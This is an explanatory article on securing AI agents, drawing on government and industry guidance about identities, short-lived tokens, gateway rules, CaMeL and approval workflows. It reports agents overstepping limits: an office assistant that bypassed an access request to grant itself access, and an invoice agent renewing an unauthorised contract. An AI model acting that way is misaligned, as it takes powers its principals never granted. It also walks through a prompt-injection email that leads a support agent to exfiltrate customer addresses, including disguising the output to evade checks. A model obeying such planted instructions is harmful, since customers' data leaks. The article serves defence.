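Six cyber agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on securing AI agents on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls the 30-page document the first from these countries specifically on agents. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) says it is for organisations that design, develop, deploy and operate agents. The agencies advise building in controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks. The mail-order company, for example, might let its agent answer questions about parcels for a few months before allowing it to change any records.

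In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, divides the work of securing agents among model developers, the companies that deploy agents, and users. It expects developers to keep working on defences against prompt injection and to help others with safeguards. Deploying companies get the most concrete list: sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring, checks on inputs and outputs, and logs. Users decide how much access to grant.

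OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. A provider that runs the agent platform takes on more of the responsibility for isolating customers and securing the service. A platform that stores credentials must protect them, and the customer must limit the access it grants. In the Drift theft, this division would make Salesloft responsible for protecting the tokens and its customers responsible for limiting what each token could access.

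The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit group, publishes the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OpenAI cites. It lists risks, including hijacked goals, misused tools and abused identities, and suggests ways to reduce each. Builders can use the list to check a design, but not to determine which firm must fix each problem.

All the guidance favours narrow access, and NIST, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum all want controls that still work when the model is wrong. The guidance is weaker on who is responsible for them. AI developers wrote or shaped two of the documents, and both leave much of the enforceable work to the customer. But the mail-order company can't make its supplier's server honour a narrower token, and none of the recommendations changes the supplier's incentives.

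### A distinct identity for each agent

Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, suggests a simple test for choosing an agent's identity in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent that does a job for the business should act under its own identity, while one that does a task for a single person should act by delegation, with both the agent's and the person's identities on each request.

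The support agent works for the business, so it should run as `support-agent`, not as Dana. Thakker would let a similar agent, which sorts support tickets, read the queue but change only labels and routing. For an agent that changes computing infrastructure, he separates proposing a change from applying it.

The agent still has to prove its identity, and a stored password would bring back the problem of leaked keys. One alternative is SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, which NIST recommends as a starting point. A service on the machine checks which program is running and gives it a signed identity document that expires soon, often within an hour. The agent's software collects a new document before the old one expires. The company has no permanent password to leave in a configuration file, but an intruder who controls the machine can still collect new documents.

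OpenAI suggests recording an agent's software components, which copy is running, the task and the session, along with the agent's name. If `support-agent` starts writing wrong addresses, the company can then check whether someone recently updated one of the agent's components.

### Tokens for one task

A database server can use an identity to determine who is making a request, but not what the current task requires. With token exchange, an agent trades a general credential for a narrower one before it uses a service. Token exchange comes from the same 2020 OAuth extension that allows a token to identify both a user and an agent.

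1. An email arrives from a customer. Ordinary code, not the model, opens a task and creates a task token linked to the agent and the customer's record.
2. The agent's client sends the task token to the authorization server, proves the agent's identity and asks for access to the database server.
3. The authorization server checks the request against the company's policy and issues a new token that expires in five minutes.
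4. The client sends the new token with each call. The database server checks who issued it, which server it is for, whether it has expired and whether it covers the call.

The new token might contain the following:

```
"sub": "support-agent"
"aud": "https://crm.example"
"iat": 1796083200
"exp": 1796083500
"task": "case-5127"
"authorization_details": [{
    "type": "customer_record",
    "identifier": "7316",
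    "actions": ["read", "change_address"] }]
```

The `aud` line restricts the token to one server, while `iat` and `exp` give the start and end times of its five-minute life, in seconds. The last part uses Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a client request one action on one resource instead of a broad permission such as "read customers". The supplier's server has to enforce those details. If it supports only "read customers", the token will still expire quickly but will give access to every customer record until then.

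Short token lifetimes also help with revocation. A server often checks a token's signature without contacting the server that issued it, so a token may keep working after the company has cancelled it. A five-minute token can keep working for at most five minutes after cancellation. Thakker warns that this benefit disappears if a thief can also take a refresh token from the same environment.

Another control, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), ties the token to its holder. The client creates a pair of keys, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. The client then signs each request with its private key, so someone who has copied only the token can't produce the signature. NIST says this can prevent many kinds of token theft. But it might not have prevented the Drift theft, because the intruder was inside the environment that held the tokens and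 could have taken any private keys stored with them.

NIST finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens on 15 September 2026 (NIST, 2026). FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that they stress checking tokens properly, managing them from issue to expiry, and monitoring continuously. The guidelines are for federal agencies and cloud providers and cover tokens in general, not only those that agents use.

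A company can also keep the credential away from the agent. A proxy, a program between the agent and the service, attaches the credential as the request goes out, so instructions injected through an email can't get the model to reveal it. Thakker says a proxy is the only way to keep the key out of the agent when a service accepts only a static key. But a proxy that attaches credentials to every request becomes a confused deputy itself. It has to check which agent is calling and where that agent may send requests.

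None of this stops a hijacked agent from misusing access that its task does require.

### Fixed rules outside the model

The company can place a gateway between the agent and its tools and let ordinary code decide on each call. A rule for address changes might look like this:

```
allow update_customer
  if record == task.record
  and changed_fields == ["address"]
  and changes_today(record) < 2
```

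The gateway takes `task.record` from the task that the company's code opened, not from the model's output. If an email claiming an emergency leads the model to try to change another record, the check still fails because that record doesn't match `task.record`. The rule has to examine the call's inputs as well as the tool's name, because a legitimate request and an attack may both use `update_customer`.

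Such rules also catch mistakes that involve no attacker. A developer quoted in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes testing an office assistant that was supposed to file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the request and tried to grant access itself.

A rule that captures the purpose of a task is harder to write. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The agent may try to renew it so that the invoices can go through. The vendor is on the approved list and the price is within the limit, so rules about vendors and amounts would allow the payment, even though nobody authorised the agent to sign a new contract. A rule against new commitments would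 stop the renewal, but only if someone had thought of that case.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends adding classifiers because fixed rules alone may not balance security and usefulness well. A classifier could flag the support agent's promise of a refund, which is hard to define in a rule. It will miss some of these promises, so it makes more sense as an addition to the record limit than as a replacement for it.

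### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

An agent is especially dangerous when it can read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages out. The Frontier Model Forum notes that practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta", and that one proposed defence is to forbid any agent from having all three abilities. An attacker then can't use a planted instruction to make the agent send out private data.

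The support agent needs all three to do its job, so the company can only narrow them. It can limit private data to one record and remove the recipient field from the email tool, so that replies always go to the address on file. It should also block less obvious ways for data to leave. If the agent can open web pages, an injected instruction could make it visit an attacker's address with customer data written into the link. Some developers block links that aren't already in a public index, according to the Forum.

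A more thorough approach is to decide the agent's steps before any untrusted text can influence them. In CaMeL, a design the Forum describes, one model writes a program in a restricted form of Python from the user's request alone. A second model, without access to tools, extracts facts such as a date or a name from untrusted documents. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where every piece of data came from and checks each tool call against a policy. An instruction planted in a document can still corrupt an extracted fact, but it can't add a step to the program.

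CaMeL needs a trusted request to start from, and the support agent's requests come from strangers. The company could instead write the possible programs itself and let the email select one:

```
kind = classify(email)        # address_change, late_parcel or other
if kind == "address_change":
    new = extract_address(email)
    update_customer(task.record, new)
elif kind == "late_parcel":
    reply(parcel_status(task.record))
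else:
    send_to_employee(email)
```

A model performs `classify` and `extract_address`, and an injected email can fool it. At worst, the email can trigger the wrong branch or supply a false address. It can't make the agent look up fifty customers, because no branch does that. The agent should also start processing each email with an empty memory. Otherwise, an instruction planted in one email could affect how the agent later handles a different customer, an attack the Forum calls memory poisoning.

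This security makes the agent somewhat less flexible. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), which introduced CaMeL, tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. A typical task also took nearly three times as much text processing, which raises the cost of running the model.

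The mail-order company's loss could be smaller or larger, depending on its emails. Three branches may be enough if nearly all the emails concern addresses and parcels, but many will end up with an employee if customers often write about several problems at once. CaMeL's guarantee also doesn't cover a planted sentence that makes a summary misleading without changing any tool call.

### Approval that people don't click through

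Several of the proposals keep a person in charge of serious steps. NIST warns of consent fatigue and compares it to an attack on phone logins, in which the attacker triggers repeated approval requests until the victim taps "allow". Even when there is no attacker, an agent that asks too often can train its user to approve requests by habit.

If the support agent handles 1,000 emails a day and Dana takes 30 seconds to check each reply, she needs 8 hours and 20 minutes a day. If fixed rules release ordinary replies and hold only 2% for her, she needs 10 minutes and has a better chance of noticing something odd. Approval therefore works best after other controls have handled most of the decisions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that when people passively click through approvals, the process may create only an illusion of oversight.

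The approval also has to come from a person. In the Biometric Update article, a hypothetical employee called Emily asks an agent to request access to a dashboard. The workflow shows her exactly what it will submit. When she agrees, it records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action. The request system accepts a matching submission only once, and the approval expires if the agent doesn't use it. A different dashboard needs a new approval. For a riskier request, Emily would have to confirm with something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey (a login key held on her device).

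That last requirement deals with the weakness in the ServiceNow demonstration, where the attacker could approve each step by sending another message. It doesn't help if Emily approves a request she has misunderstood.

OpenAI points out that approving an outgoing message comes too late to protect data the agent has already read, because the data may leave by another permitted route. Controls should therefore limit what the agent reads as well as what it sends.

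NIST mentions "flight plans" as a way to reduce interruptions. The user approves a list of planned actions once, and the agent then follows it. This suits tasks with predictable steps, such as moving files between two folders. An agent that often has to leave the plan will still interrupt the user often.

### Logs that an agent can't alter

A log is useful after an incident only if neither the agent nor anyone controlling it can edit the entries. The simplest protection is to have the system that receives the agent's calls write the log. For example, the database server records each call in its own log, and the support agent has no tool that can change it.

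The company can also make later changes visible with a chain of hashes. Let *e*ᵢ be the *i*th entry and *H* a hash function such as SHA-256. Each entry's hash includes the previous one:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means joining the two pieces of text. If someone changes entry 40, *h*₄₀ and every later hash also change. An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate the whole chain, so the company should regularly store the latest hash on a separate system. The company can use the chain to detect altered entries, but not entries that were false when the server wrote them.

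OpenAI recommends linking each log entry to the person or system that started the work, the running agent, the task, the action and its effect. For the support agent, an entry would link case 5127 to the email and to the change in record 7316. If the company later finds that the agent leaked data, it can notify only the affected customers.

### One malicious email, with the controls off and on

Suppose the attacker once bought a coat from the mail-order company and writes from his own address, so he passes any check on the sender. His email contains the same planted instruction as before, to send him fifty customers' names and addresses.

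With the controls off, the agent uses the shared account `crm-service`, the model follows the instruction, and the addresses leave in its reply.

With the controls on, the company's code opens a task for the attacker's own record before any model reads the email. Under the fixed-branch design, the model can only choose among the three branches, so it never requests the fifty records. If the company has instead kept an ordinary agent that chooses its own steps, the model could still follow the attacker's instruction.

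| Step in the attack | Controls off | Controls on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the email | It follows the instruction | Training makes this less likely | Some attempts succeed |
| The model requests fifty records | The shared account may read them all | The token covers one record, and the server refuses the rest | The supplier's server may ignore the restriction |
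| The model writes the addresses into a reply | Nothing checks the reply | A rule holds any reply with data from another customer's record | The model may disguise the addresses, for example by spelling them backwards |
| The email tool sends the reply | It goes to the attacker | Dana checks replies that the rule holds | A disguised reply may never reach her |
| The company investigates | The log shows `crm-service` | The log shows `support-agent`, case 5127 and the refused request | Someone has to read the log |

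The token is the most important control against this attack. If the supplier enforces it, the attacker gets only his own address, which he already knows. If the supplier doesn't, the company depends on a text rule that a determined attacker could evade. In that case, the company's own gateway should allow `find_customer` to return only the task's record. Sending replies only to the address on file would stop an instruction to send the data elsewhere, but it doesn't help in this attack because the attacker is a customer.

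OpenAI's "maximum completed effect" is a useful measure for comparing the two set-ups. It is the most serious outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision. Turning the controls on, if they work, reduces this from the disclosure of every record that `crm-service` can read to a wrong change to one customer's contact details.

A request that passes all these controls can still hurt someone. If a thief takes over a customer's mailbox and asks for a new delivery address, the sender check succeeds, the token covers the right record, the rule allows the change, and the email contains no injection for a filter to find. To stop the thief, the company would need a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, at least while an expensive parcel is on its way.

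### Tasks whose access needs are unknown in advance

The one-record token works because an address change involves one customer. An agent asked why returns rose in November may need orders, courier reports and customer emails, and nobody can list the right records beforehand. Tight permissions would make it fail, so it would need broad ones, which would bring back the original risk.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a possible compromise called adaptive least privilege, in which an agent gets a permission when a step requires it and loses it right after. The Forum treats this approach as an open research question. Recurring jobs are particularly difficult, because an agent that updates a calendar from an inbox every day would have to keep asking for the same access.

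A company shouldn't rely on the model's explanation when deciding whether to grant it more access, since an injected email can supply a convincing one. The company could give the agent access to order totals automatically but require approval for names and addresses. It could also give the agent a copy of the data without names, which would be enough for many questions about returns. Some investigations will still need broad access, and then it is safer to stop the agent from either reading outside text or sending messages.

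### What the controls cost to build

The mail-order company's agent has only a few tools, so a programmer could write rules for all of them fairly quickly. A general office assistant with hundreds of tools would need many more rules, and someone would have to revise them whenever a tool changed. Thakker considers a short list of forbidden commands a reasonable first step for a team just starting. Such a list is quick to write, but unlike a list of permitted actions, it doesn't block commands its author didn't anticipate.

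Much of the cost also falls on firms other than the one that wants the protection. The supplier has to build support for narrow tokens, which its other customers may not have asked for. NIST expects consumers to keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy to use.

The guidance doesn't give the cost of these controls or measure how many incidents they prevent. A Stanford researcher said in March 2026 that comparisons of incident rates between frameworks did not yet exist. The measured evidence comes from tests of single controls and mostly favours fixed limits, such as the output check that kept planted secrets from leaking. The argument for distinct identities and short-lived tokens is based on how they work and on thefts such as Drift.

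| Control | Gap it addresses | Evidence | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct identity per agent | Shared accounts hide who acted and are hard to switch off | Sound mechanism, no measured effect on incidents | Available for companies, early for consumers' agents |
| Short-lived tokens for one task and service | Stolen keys and excessive access | Past thefts show the need, effect on agents unmeasured | Standards exist, but each service must enforce them |
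| Tokens tied to a key | Copied tokens that anyone can use | Stops a thief who has only the token | Standard exists, MCP still uses bearer tokens |
| Fixed rules outside the model | Harmful requests from a misled model | No leaks in 15,000 attacks on a planted secret | Usable now where someone can define the limits |
| Separation of data from instructions | Untrusted text that chooses actions | CaMeL completed 77% of benchmark tasks, against 84% undefended | Research design, though simple versions are easy to build |
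| Human approval | Serious or irreversible steps | Mixed: OpenAI's confirmation policy helped one model a lot and another very little | Widely available, no agreed standard |
| Logs the agent can't alter | Missing or false records | Helps investigation, doesn't prevent the action | Established technique, but linking entries to tasks takes extra work |
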